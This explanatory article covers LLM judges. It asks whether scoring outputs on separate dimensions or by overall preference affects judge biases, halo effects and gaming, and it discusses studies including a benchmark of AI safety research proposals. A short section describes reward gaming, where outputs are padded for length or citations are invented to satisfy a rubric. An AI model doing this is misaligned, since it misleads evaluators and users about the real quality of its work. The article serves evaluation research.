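# Scoring AI Outputs on Separate Dimensions or by Overall Preference: Effects on Judge Bias and Gaming

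## How language models are used as judges

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates outputs, usually those of other models. A program gives it the original task, one or more answers and instructions for judging them. The judge writes a verdict, often after a short explanation, and the program extracts a letter or number from it. In the simplest setup, the judge picks the better of two answers without being given a definition of "better". Alternatively, the judge can score each answer separately on named qualities, called dimensions, such as methodological rigour or practical usefulness. A rubric is a written list of dimensions or criteria with instructions for scoring them. The evidence is mixed on whether separate scores are more informative than a single verdict, less biased, or harder to raise without improving the work.

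Developers often use judges to score benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which they compare models. HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, has 5,000 test cases and 48,562 yes-or-no criteria, according to Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. No team of doctors could check all of those by hand for every new model. Leaderboards, which rank many models, can use judges' verdicts instead of people's votes. Judges also supply rewards in training. A model produces answers, a judge scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely, including those the judge scored highly by mistake.

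### Why judges replaced much human rating

Human graders are slow and expensive, especially when the task needs experts. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) estimates that a thousand human judgements cost upwards of $1,000 and take several days, while an LLM judge can produce as many in a few hours for $10 to $50. These figures are rough, but the gap is so wide that greater precision would hardly matter. Older automatic measures were even cheaper, but they mostly counted how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, which helps little when a question has many good answers.

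LLM judges were cheap, but their use also depended on some evidence that their verdicts resembled human ones. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) provided it. The paper introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. LLM judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared six models' answers in pairs. When GPT-4 and a human both picked a winner between first-turn answers, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two humans. Counting ties lowers these figures to 66% and 63%. Agreement ranged from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, so the judge was least dependable in the comparisons where a developer would most want help.

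Later assessments are less favourable. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, calls judges a scalable alternative to human evaluation but describes their reliability as mixed. RAND, the American research organisation, finds existing judges biased, fragile and inconsistent with expert opinion, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields.

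### The common formats

The formats in use today go back to the MT-Bench paper by Zheng and colleagues. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two outputs and picks one or declares a tie. In single-output scoring, the judge scores one output on its own. Zheng and colleagues call this single answer grading, and others call it pointwise or absolute scoring. Either format can include a reference answer for the judge to check against.

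The wording of the prompt matters as much as the format. Suppose the outputs are research reports. A prompt for an overall preference could be as short as this:

> Here are a task and two reports, A and B. Which report is better? Answer A, B or tie.

A pairwise comparison on one dimension keeps the two reports and narrows the question:

> Here are a task and two reports, A and B. Which report used the more rigorous methods? Disregard how useful its findings are. Answer A, B or tie.

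Single-output scores on two dimensions take the rival away as well:

> Here are a task and one report. Rate from 1 to 5 how rigorous the report's methods are, then how useful its findings would be to someone working on the problem. Give both numbers.

Many real prompts fall somewhere between the first and the second. The original MT-Bench prompt for pairwise comparison tells the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and then to output one letter as its verdict. The prompt doesn't specify how much each quality should count, so the judge has to apply an unstated weighting of its own, an implicit frame. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged that they had combined several dimensions into a single measure, and they suggested that later work separate them.

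Their data also give an early hint of how much the format alone matters. They converted GPT-4's single-output scores into wins and losses and compared them with its pairwise verdicts. When both formats produced a winner on the first-turn questions, they picked the same one 97% of the time. Agreement fell to 70% when ties were included, partly because single scores on a ten-point scale were often equal. So for GPT-4 in 2023, judging models of very unequal strength, scoring outputs one at a time produced more ties but seldom reversed a result. Neither format scored dimensions separately, so the comparison doesn't show what effect that would have.

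### From pairwise verdicts to a ranking

Pairwise comparison yields a heap of wins and losses, and a leaderboard needs a list. The usual way across is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each competitor $i$ a strength $\beta_i$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}.$$

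Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, use the same curve, scaled so that a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one. A model that wins 64 of 100 comparisons against another leads it by about 100 points. The traditional Elo method updates the ratings after every game, raising the winner's rating more when the win was unexpected, while a Bradley–Terry fit uses all the results at once.

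Models can be ranked from pairwise comparisons without comparing every pair. A hundred models make 4,950 pairs, but it is generally enough for the comparisons to link all the models, directly or through other models. This method assumes that one number per model, its strength, accounts for all the results. The assumption fails if A tends to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, which can easily happen when different qualities decide different comparisons. A rating also depends on what the judge took "better" to mean. Developers can fit one ranking to comparisons on rigour and another to comparisons on usefulness, so they don't need overall preference judgments to rank models.

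### Biases, halo and gaming

Position bias is a tendency to favour an output because of where it appears. Zheng and colleagues tested for it by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, showing judges the two similar answers, and then swapping the order. GPT-4 gave the same result in both orders 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 24%. The prompt included an instruction not to let order influence the judgment. Near-identical answers make this a hard test. A simple precaution is to run every comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same output wins both times.

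Position bias can also occur when a judge scores a single output. A judge choosing among written descriptions of a 1, a 2 and a 3 is in effect answering a multiple-choice question, and Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that judges working from a rubric tend to prefer score options at particular places in the list. For most models, a few random reorderings of the options were enough to reduce the resulting error, though agreement with human raters improved mainly for the models that had a strong bias to begin with.

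Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer outputs whether or not the extra words add anything. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing numbered lists and padded each one with a reworded copy of its list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version above the original in 21 of 23 cases, while GPT-4 did so in two.

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs, or those of related models, more than their quality warrants. This is hard to measure because a strong model may be right to prefer its own work. Pombal and colleagues avoided the problem by using criteria that a program can check, which gave them the correct verdict in every case. They measured how often a judge passes work that fails a criterion, then divided the rate for the judge's own work by the rate for work from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.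 On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20, but 97% of its verdicts were correct, so the ratio compares fairly rare errors. On IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions such as "use no commas", they tested open-weight judges in several formats and found the bias significantly worse in pairwise comparison than in single-output scoring, with or without a rubric. They suspect that a judge recognises its own answer more easily when it sees another answer beside it.

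The halo effect is the spread of a judge's general impression, or of its view of one quality, into its scores for other qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men on separate traits, such as intelligence, physique and leadership, were more closely correlated than he thought the traits themselves could be. Correlated scores do not prove a halo effect, since careful researchers may well also write useful reports. They suggest one when they are more closely correlated than the qualities themselves. An overall preference cannot reveal a halo effect because it gives only one score.

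Gaming means raising a score without a matching improvement in the quality it is meant to measure. The padded lists are a small example, since anyone can raise their score by writing more if the judge rewards length. A rubric changes what can be exploited. In Commey's example, a system can superficially satisfy a criterion that rewards citations by inventing them. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it, because training that rewards high scores reinforces whatever produces them, including padding and false citations.

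### What changes when separate scores replace a single verdict

Moving from "which is better?" to a sheet of scores sounds like one change. It can be three:

1. The judge may compare two outputs, or score each output alone.
2. It may give one overall verdict, or one for each of several dimensions.
3. If there are several dimensions, a single call to the judge may cover them all, or each may get a call of its own.

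These choices are largely independent. The second sample prompt above changes the question and keeps the comparison. The MT-Bench single-answer prompt keeps the question but scores a single answer instead of comparing two. A developer who replaces overall preferences with rubric scores, each from its own call, has changed all three, and if the new scores are better, the developer can't tell from that result alone which change improved them.

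Current advice tends to favor judging on named criteria, but it differs on whether to compare responses and whether to score all the criteria in one call. Commey recommends replacing "Which is better?" with a question about which response better satisfies named criteria. Commey's sample prompt shows the judge both responses and asks, in one call, for scores on four criteria for each and then a winner. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, tells evaluators to measure the components of a capability separately, or at least without confusing them, and to check judges against human ratings. OpenAI's *Evaluation best practices* recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail verdicts as more reliable, reasoning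 that language models are better at telling options apart than at open-ended generation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* suggests giving each dimension its own structured rubric and a separate judge.

There is some direct evidence on the third choice. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) kept the outputs and criteria fixed and varied only whether the judge assessed the criteria one at a time or all together. On HealthBench, the two methods agreed on 89% of individual criteria when the judge was the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, but the full set of verdicts matched in only 36% of cases, because a case can have ten criteria and one changed verdict spoils the match. Repeat runs with different random seeds agreed at least 98% of the time, so chance does not explain the difference between the methods. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark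 for judges that handle images as well as text, used pairwise comparisons and found that GPT-4o followed individual criteria less well when one call covered them all. It suggests that this happens because a model writes its verdicts in sequence, so each depends on those before it and they tend to favour the same response.

Separate calls also have drawbacks, however. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges saw one criterion at a time than when they saw the whole list. The judge also still sees the entire output in each call, so a strong general impression can affect its score for rigour even if the word "usefulness" isn't in the prompt.

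Most experiments vary only one or two of these choices. Interpreting a result for or against separate scores therefore requires knowing which choices the experiment varied and which it held fixed. For instance, a finding that pairwise comparison increases self-preference is not evidence against asking about one dimension at a time.

A developer who uses several scores also has a fourth choice to make, the aggregation rule, which is the formula that turns the scores into one number or decision. Anthropic lists weighted totals with a threshold, a requirement that every grader pass the output, and mixtures of the two. If the developer names the dimensions but not the rule, the judge may apply one of its own. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave six open-weight judges the exact results on five criteria and told them to name no winner when the criteria conflicted.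 With their reasoning modes off, the judges still named a winner in 9% to 81% of 1,345 such conflicts, depending on the model.

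## A worked example with a rigorous report and a useful one

The two reports in this example are invented, and so are their scores. Report A describes careful experiments on a question that few people need answered. Report B takes shortcuts in its methods, but someone working on the problem could use its findings immediately. On ten-point scales, A scores 9 for rigour and 4 for usefulness, while B scores 5 for rigour and 8 for usefulness. We assume for now that these scores are correct.

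A judge that has to say which report is better must trade one quality against the other. The simplest way to write down such a trade is a weighted sum. Let $w$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight on rigour, which leaves $1 - w$ for usefulness:

$$\text{overall value} = w \times \text{rigour} + (1 - w) \times \text{usefulness}.$$

For the two reports this gives

$$A = 9w + 4(1 - w) = 4 + 5w, \qquad B = 5w + 8(1 - w) = 8 - 3w.$$

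A wins when $w$ exceeds 0.5, because then $4 + 5w > 8 - 3w$. Its lead over B is $8w - 4$ points.

| Weight on rigour ($w$) | Value of A | Value of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.5 | 7.1 | B wins by 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Tie |
| 0.55 | 6.75 | 6.35 | A wins by 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 7.5 | 5.9 | A wins by 1.6 |

The weight $w$ expresses the judge's implicit frame as one number. Two judges can agree on all four scores and still return opposite verdicts if one has a weight of 0.45 and the other 0.55. A one-letter answer doesn't reveal the weight, and a written explanation helps only a little, since praise for A's methods is compatible with any weight above 0.5.

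### What a 60% win rate can mean

If the judge compares the reports ten times, using $w = 0.7$ in six runs and $w = 0.3$ in the other four, A wins 60% of the runs. No run is close, since the winner leads by 1.6 points each time.

A small difference in quality can produce the same win rate. In another invented example, report C scores 6.9 for rigour and 6.4 for usefulness, while report D scores 6.5 and 6.1. C is better on both, so it leads however the two scores are weighted, but only by 0.3 to 0.4 points. If the judge's estimate of each report's overall value has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, C also wins about 60% of the time. In both examples, the Bradley–Terry model gives the same lead, $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ on its strength scale, or about 70 Elo points.

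More runs will average out the error between C and D and confirm that C is slightly better, but for A and B they will only measure more precisely how often this judge favours rigour. A developer who has the separate scores can tell which case it is. A leads by four points on rigour and trails by four on usefulness, so the winner depends on what the report is for. Someone choosing a result to build on might set $w$ at 0.8, and someone looking for ideas to try this week might set it at 0.2. Both can calculate the winner from the same four scores without calling the judge again.

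A win rate can even favour the report with the lower average value. Suppose the judge uses $w = 0.51$ in six runs and $w = 0.1$ in four. A still wins 60%, but it wins by 0.08 points and loses by 3.2, so B is ahead by about 1.2 points on average. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this problem in general form, using the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is missing from the data a model learns from. It proves that fitting the Bradley–Terry model to such comparisons, given enough data, ranks options by Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the others. The size of an option's wins therefore doesn't affect its rank.

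Siththaranjan and colleagues also worked with a real mixture of standards. Anthropic had published a dataset of human preferences in which people chose the more helpful response in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Merging the two sets is like mixing $w = 1$ with $w = 0$. The researchers trained models to estimate a range of possible scores for each response instead of just one, and the spread helped identify where the two standards conflicted.

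How much can anyone recover from the verdicts alone? Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, give an exact answer for forced choices between two options. Their model has three quantities for each pair. The first, $\mu$, is the overall lean towards one option, and it fixes the share of choices that option receives at $(1 + \mu)/2$. The second, $\tau$, is persistent disagreement: the variance between annotators in their average preference. The third, $\alpha$, is the share of responses that would have been ties or abstentions if the form had allowed them. Anonymous forced choices determine $\mu$ and nothing more. The other two can take any non-negative values that satisfy

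$$\alpha \le 1 - |\mu|, \qquad \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2.$$

A 60% win rate means $\mu = 0.2$, so $\tau$ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. It is 0 when annotators differ only through random error, as with C and D. It would reach its maximum of 0.96 in the comparison of A and B if 60% of annotators always used $w = 0.7$ and the rest always used $w = 0.3$. The win rate would also be 60% if four in five annotators saw no difference and chose at random, while the remaining fifth always chose A.

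Saravanan and colleagues prove that two additions to the data resolve the ambiguity. Letting annotators abstain reveals $\alpha$, and asking the same annotator the same question twice reveals $\tau$. In both of the 60% cases, two labels from different annotators disagree 48% of the time. Two labels from the same annotator also disagree 48% of the time if the cause is random error, but they never disagree if each annotator has a fixed weight.

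The second remedy works only if the same standard is used for every label. A model judge that picked a new weight in each run would disagree with itself 48% of the time, just as it would if it were making random errors, so repeat runs could not distinguish the two cases. Separate scores for rigour and usefulness would reveal which was happening, provided the judge gives them consistently.

### Hidden weights in peer review

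Like the judge in the example, reviewers at academic conferences often score a paper on several criteria and then give it an overall rating. Reviewers differ in how they weigh criteria such as novelty, significance and methodological soundness, which the philosopher Carole Lee called "commensuration bias" in 2015. *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review* (2018) describes a conference whose chairs wanted "exciting but imperfect papers" over "safe but solid" ones, which is close to asking for B over A. The chairs gave reviewers detailed instructions for turning criteria scores into a recommendation. The paper instead proposes learning one rule from all the reviews and applying it to each reviewer's criteria scores, replacing that reviewer's own overall recommendation.

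Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, estimated such a rule from the 75,859 reviews submitted for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. Reviewers rated presentation, soundness and contribution from 1 to 4 and the whole paper from 0 to 10, in steps of two. Contribution accounted for 47% of the criteria's power to predict the overall rating. The overall rating in a typical review differed from the common rule's prediction by about 0.8 points. When Kitch and Shah replaced every overall rating with the rule's prediction, 16% of accept-or-reject decisions changed.

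The 16% figure comes from a simplified model in which the papers with the highest average ratings get in. Many papers sit near the cut-off, and in the same model changing a single reviewer's rating by one step would flip about 30% of decisions, so 16% does not require large disagreements about weights. Some reviewers will also have had good reasons for their ratings that none of the three criteria covers. Still, the way reviewers combined their scores affected many outcomes, even though they had already written down a separate score for each criterion.

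The same method works on model judges. Kitch and Shah fitted separate rules to human reviews of ICLR 2024 papers and to reviews of the same papers by two models of that period, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. On a ten-point scale, GPT-4o's overall ratings scattered around its rule by roughly 0.6 points, while the human ratings scattered around theirs by about 1.1. Llama's ratings scattered almost as much as the human ones, even though one would expect a single model to be steadier than a group of people with different priorities. Shifting weights could produce that scatter, but so could anything else in a paper that affected the overall rating without affecting the three scores.

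Their results also show that the example's formula is too simple, because a weighted sum gives an extra point of rigour the same value in every report. For the ICLR 2026 reviewers, raising one criterion by a point added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other criteria were at 1 or 2, and about 1.2 when they were at 3 or 4. A fully linear rule predicted the ratings worse than any of the more flexible rules that Kitch and Shah tried. Other schemes set a minimum for each quality, so that usefulness can't make up for poor methods. A developer with separate scores can apply any of these rules, but someone has to choose which one.

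### A bonus for polish

Suppose report B also has tidy headings and a confident tone, neither of which makes its methods sounder or its findings more useful. The judge nevertheless adds a bonus of $b$ points to B's overall value, which becomes $8 - 3w + b$. B now wins whenever

$$b > 8w - 4.$$

To change the result, the bonus has to exceed 1.6 points on the ten-point scale at $w = 0.7$, but only 0.4 points at $w = 0.55$. Polish thus matters most when the judge's weights give the two reports nearly equal scores, because a small bonus can then decide every run.

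The verdicts alone would not show this. Rearranging the inequality shows that A wins only if $w$ exceeds $0.5 + b/8$, so a bonus of 0.4 has the same effect as raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.55. A developer who sees B win can't tell whether the headings swayed the judge or the judge gives usefulness more weight. If the judge scores the two qualities separately and keeps polish out of both scores, the developer still has 9 and 4 for A and 5 and 8 for B. At $w = 0.55$, the formula then correctly puts A ahead by 0.4 points.

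That protection disappears if polish gets into the separate scores. Let it raise both of B's scores by $b$. Their weighted sum is then

$$w(5 + b) + (1 - w)(8 + b) = 8 - 3w + b,$$

which is exactly the value that B had under the overall verdict. The developer has two numbers instead of one and is no better off, because both are wrong by the same amount. This is a halo effect, and no choice of $w$ removes it.

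Between these extremes, the effect depends on how much polish raises each score. If it raises rigour by $b_r$ and usefulness by $b_u$, B's total rises by $wb_r + (1 - w)b_u$. A bonus of 0.5 on usefulness alone adds only 0.225 at $w = 0.55$, and A still wins. So separate scores reduce the effect of polish only to the extent that the judge can keep it out of at least one of them. Experimenters usually test whether a given judge can do this by adding an irrelevant feature to an output and seeing which scores change.

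### How the form of a question changes people's weights

The judge in the example changed its weight for no particular reason. In people, the weight can depend on the kind of answer they are asked to give. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, asked participants about two candidates for a job as a production engineer. The first scored 86 for technical knowledge and 76 for human relations, and the second scored 78 and 91. Most participants who chose between the two picked the first. Others did a matching task, in which one score was missing and they filled in the value that would make the candidates equally attractive. Their answers typically implied a preference for the second.

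Suppose the missing score in the matching task is the 91, and a participant writes 85. This participant would consider the candidates equal if the second scored 85, so with the actual 91 the second must be better. In a weighted sum, the first candidate wins only if technical knowledge has a weight above 15/23, or about 0.65. Most of the people who chose between the candidates acted as if their weight were higher than that, while an answer of 85 corresponds to a weight of only 0.53. Tversky and colleagues attributed the difference to the prominence effect, in which the most prominent attribute, here technical knowledge, counts for more in a choice than in matching.

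Ratings seem to weaken the prominence effect without removing it. Fischer and Hawkins (1993), in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, found that people's judgments on rating scales fell between their choices and their matching answers. If a model judge behaved the same way and treated rigour as the more important quality, it would favour A more often when asked to pick a winner than when asked to rate both reports. However, participants saw both candidates whether they were choosing or matching, so the prominence effect is not evidence about what happens when a judge sees only one report.

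Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, studied that second question. Participants in each of Hsee's experiments said how much they would pay for something, and the main difference between the groups was whether they saw both options or one. In one experiment, 112 students imagined hiring a programmer to work in a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 programs in KY and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. In another, 202 students priced two CD players that held several discs. One had less sound distortion (0.003% against 0.01%) and the other held more discs (20 against 5). Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, report the average amounts:

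| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer with 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Programmer with 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD player with 0.003% distortion, 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD player with 0.01% distortion, 20 discs | $204 | $256 |

In both experiments the order reversed. When participants saw both candidates, the evidence for the experienced programmer's lead was weak (p = 0.1), but the shift between the two conditions was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

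Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison and so have less influence when people see an option alone. The students knew what a 4.9 average meant at their own university, but not whether 10 programs in KY was a lot. They rated how clear an idea they had of each on a scale from 1 to 4, and the average was 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for experience. When they saw both candidates, they could tell that one had written seven times as many programs as the other.

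Hsee then tested the explanation by making the hard attribute easier to judge. Some participants in the CD player experiment learned that distortion on the market ran from 0.002% at best to 0.012% at worst. The reversal disappeared. These participants would pay more for the player with less distortion whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177). This is stronger evidence for the explanation than the reversals themselves, because the products stayed the same and only the participants' knowledge changed.

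For some pairs, it is fairly clear whether people judged better when they saw both options or only one. Hsee and colleagues describe a study in which people priced sets of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw both sets offered more for the larger one, which contained everything of value in the smaller. Among people who saw only one set, those who saw the smaller one offered more. They could easily notice broken pieces, but it was hard to tell whether 31 intact pieces was a good number.

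### When comparison has the advantage

Rigour could be hard to score in a single report, as KY experience was for a single programmer. Suppose a judge reads A alone and sees that it used 400 test cases and two control conditions. Without knowing what similar reports do, the judge may not know whether that deserves a 9 or a 6, so it may choose a middling score. Suppose it gives A a 7 for rigour and B a 6, and still gives them 4 and 8 for usefulness. The values become $4 + 3w$ and $8 - 2w$, and A now needs a weight above 0.8 to win, where 0.5 was enough before. Even if the developer chose $w = 0.6$ with care, the formula will return the wrong report because the rigour scores are too close together. A judge that saw both reports would be more likely to notice that A's methods were far stronger.

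Neither Tversky and colleagues nor Hsee tested language models, so their results don't show that model judges behave this way. A model trained on thousands of papers may be able to tell what counts as a large sample, and may have trouble judging quite different things alone. Hsee's design would be easy to repeat with a model by having it score outputs alone and in pairs, then again after telling it the usual range.

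Comparison also has risks. In *On Preferring A to B While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes as "far too simple" the view that joint evaluation is more reliable because it offers more information. Putting two options side by side draws attention to whatever differs between them, which may hardly matter in use. With two research reports, that difference could be the length of the bibliography.

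A judge can also see two reports together without giving an overall verdict. In the programmer experiment, participants who saw both candidates named a salary for each. Seeing the second candidate helped them, and a judge can get the same help while comparing two reports on rigour alone. If a judge has to score each report by itself, the CD player experiment suggests telling it the range from worst to best. Hsee and colleagues tried this with 294 students who rated an applicant from the score on an unfamiliar exam. With no information about the exam, the average rating rose only from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for a score of 1,400. When students knew that these were the worst and best possible scores, it rose from 3.0 to 8.3. A rubric that describes a 2 and a 9 for rigour might similarly help a judge that sees one report at a time.

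## AI safety research proposals judged by overall preference

The scores for reports A and B were assumed to be correct. Nobody has correct scores for real research, so developers usually check a judge against experts, who often disagree with one another. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a benchmark built from experts' overall preferences between AI safety research proposals. The experts used a written rubric, so it is possible to see where model judges departed from it.

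### How the benchmark turns scores into labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to fellows in a four-month research programme at Anthropic. They had Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, work backwards from each proposal to questions that might have prompted it. They added some questions of their own and kept 45 in all as seed questions. The same model then wrote 80 short proposals for each question, and several rounds of selection cut these to three per question, or 135 in total. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human-written ones. Baig and colleagues think this raised their quality, and it probably also made them harder to tell apart.

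Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety judged the proposals, with four researchers assigned to each seed question. Each researcher read the question's three proposals side by side and scored them alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for solo work and four for discussion.

Researchers gave every proposal three scores from 1 to 5. The high-level score covered the problem, the research question and the deliverable, and the approach score covered the planned methods. The overall score rated the whole proposal against familiar kinds of work, from a typical model-written idea (1) to one from an experienced full-time researcher (5). Researchers also rated their confidence for each seed question as weak, medium or strong.

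Under the rubric, the overall score was by default the average of the other two, but researchers could give more weight to whichever mattered more in that area of research. In the terms of the worked example, $w$ was 0.5 by default. Baig and colleagues asked the researchers to concentrate on the overall score and described the other two as less important.

Only the overall score determined the benchmark's labels. A pair of proposals qualified if one researcher was strongly confident in both judgments after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. That gave 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them. Baig and colleagues therefore limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. In 18 of the 92, both proposals answer the same seed question. A single researcher supplied the labels for 38 of the 92.

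### How often the researchers agreed

Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing each researcher's preferences with those of the two people who judged the same proposals but did not take part in that researcher's discussion. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
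| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues emphasise a rise from 53% to 68%, which combines the effect of discussion with that of keeping only strongly confident judgments. Discussion without this filter didn't help. Discussion may have improved some judgments, but the results would look much the same if it mainly helped researchers recognise which of their judgments to trust. The 68% figure is also based on only about 60 comparisons. Averaging two partners' solo scores gave 57%, so pooling their opinions without discussion did not produce the same gain.

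Requiring a two-point gap raised agreement further, to 83% for proposals that answered the same question (only 18 comparisons) and 79% for the rest. For the final 92 pairs, Baig and colleagues estimated expert accuracy at 77%. In many pairs, no outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the team drew a score for each proposal from those who had judged it and checked whether the higher score went to the proposal that the label favoured. Other ways of applying the ten-appearance limit would have given estimates from 70% to 82%.

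The 77% agreement rate applies only to pairs that were included because one expert was confident and saw a large difference. For research proposals in general, agreement in this group was barely above chance. Having more time and material doesn't seem to raise agreement much. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, compared independent reviewers' preferences between papers submitted to the same conference, using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, and found that the reviewers agreed 61% of the time.

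Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and had a model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The largest group, 23%, came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. Another 17% came from someone misreading a proposal. In 21%, the researchers judged a proposal's importance, tractability or novelty differently, or disagreed about how to combine them. Two people who disagree about a proposal's novelty will still disagree if they score novelty separately. Scoring each quality separately and combining the scores with fixed weights would settle only the cases where people agree on the qualities but weigh them differently. Those cases are an unknown share of the 21%.

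### Agreement on named dimensions

Experts might agree more about a proposal's approach than about its overall quality. Baig and colleagues collected the scores needed to test this, but they do not report how much experts agreed on the two component scores, research question and approach, or how closely either one tracks the overall score. A correlation with the overall score would mean little, because the rubric defined that score as roughly an average of the two components. The experts' instructions also included a note that the component scores typically correlate, which may have encouraged them to give similar scores for both.

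Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report agreement by dimension in *Ideation Arena*. They had 105 computer scientists compare pairs of model-written research ideas and give five verdicts on each pair. When at least two experts judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time on overall quality, 56.5% on significance, 55.9% on specificity, 54.4% on novelty and 53.8% on feasibility. Experts could declare ties, so these figures are not directly comparable with those from TASTE. Within the study, however, experts agreed no more often on any single dimension than on overall quality. They gave all five verdicts on a pair together, so a halo effect may have made the dimensions look more alike than if different people had judged each one.

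In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six dimensions, and the average correlation between experts was 0.57. They agreed least about soundness, the dimension closest to rigour.

Experts can also disagree about where one dimension ends and another begins. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) rated critiques of arguments on subjects such as ethics and AI safety, which have no answer key. Their dimensions included centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the argument) and strength (how well the attack succeeds). For one critique of an argument about voting systems, a rater gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while another gave 0.34 and 0.94. The products are almost equal, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave an overall score of 0.35, so they agreed on the critique's quality despite scoring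 the two dimensions differently. Cooper and colleagues found this ambiguity common enough that they advise using only the product of the two scores. The high-level and approach scores in TASTE could have the same problem, since a reader can blame a disappointing experiment on either the question or the method.

### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models released between October 2025 and July 2026. In the main test, they gave a model the rubric and two proposals and asked it to estimate the probability that a particular researcher had given the first proposal the higher overall score. They averaged the estimates over both orders of the proposals, and over prompts with and without the seed questions. Accuracy ranged from 41% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Anthropic's Fable 5.

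A judge that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. The top score alone is therefore weak evidence of skill. Fable 5's accuracy rose with its reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest, which is somewhat better evidence. When Baig and colleagues asked the models for their own judgment instead of a prediction, Fable 5 stayed at 60% and Opus 5, another Anthropic model, rose from 51% to 62%.

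In an online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators accepted that the gap between 60% and 77% would be more fairly described as models doing worse than pairs of researchers who had talked, rather than one model doing worse than one person. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. In *InsightPro*, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correlated with the experts' at 0.59, about as well as the experts' scores correlated with each other, except on soundness. But the ideas being scored came from six systems and covered 12 fields, so the differences between them may have been easier to see.

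Baig and colleagues also had models score each proposal separately, to two decimal places, and then compared the scores within each pair. At maximum effort, Fable 5 matched the labels on 58% of pairs this way and 60% when it saw both proposals together, a difference of about two pairs. The prompts also differed, because the single-proposal version always included the seed question. Fable 5's pairwise accuracy with the question included comes to about 62%, and the gap is still well within the noise.

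Bao and colleagues found a larger difference between the formats when they tested older models on the novelty of scientific hypotheses. When the models scored hypotheses one at a time, they gave many of them nearly the same middling score, and picking winners by these scores matched scientists' preferences about as often as chance. Direct comparison raised the match to between 53% and 61%, but the models' choices shifted when the researchers reworded the question without changing its logic. Fable 5 may have avoided some of these near-ties because it gave scores to two decimal places.

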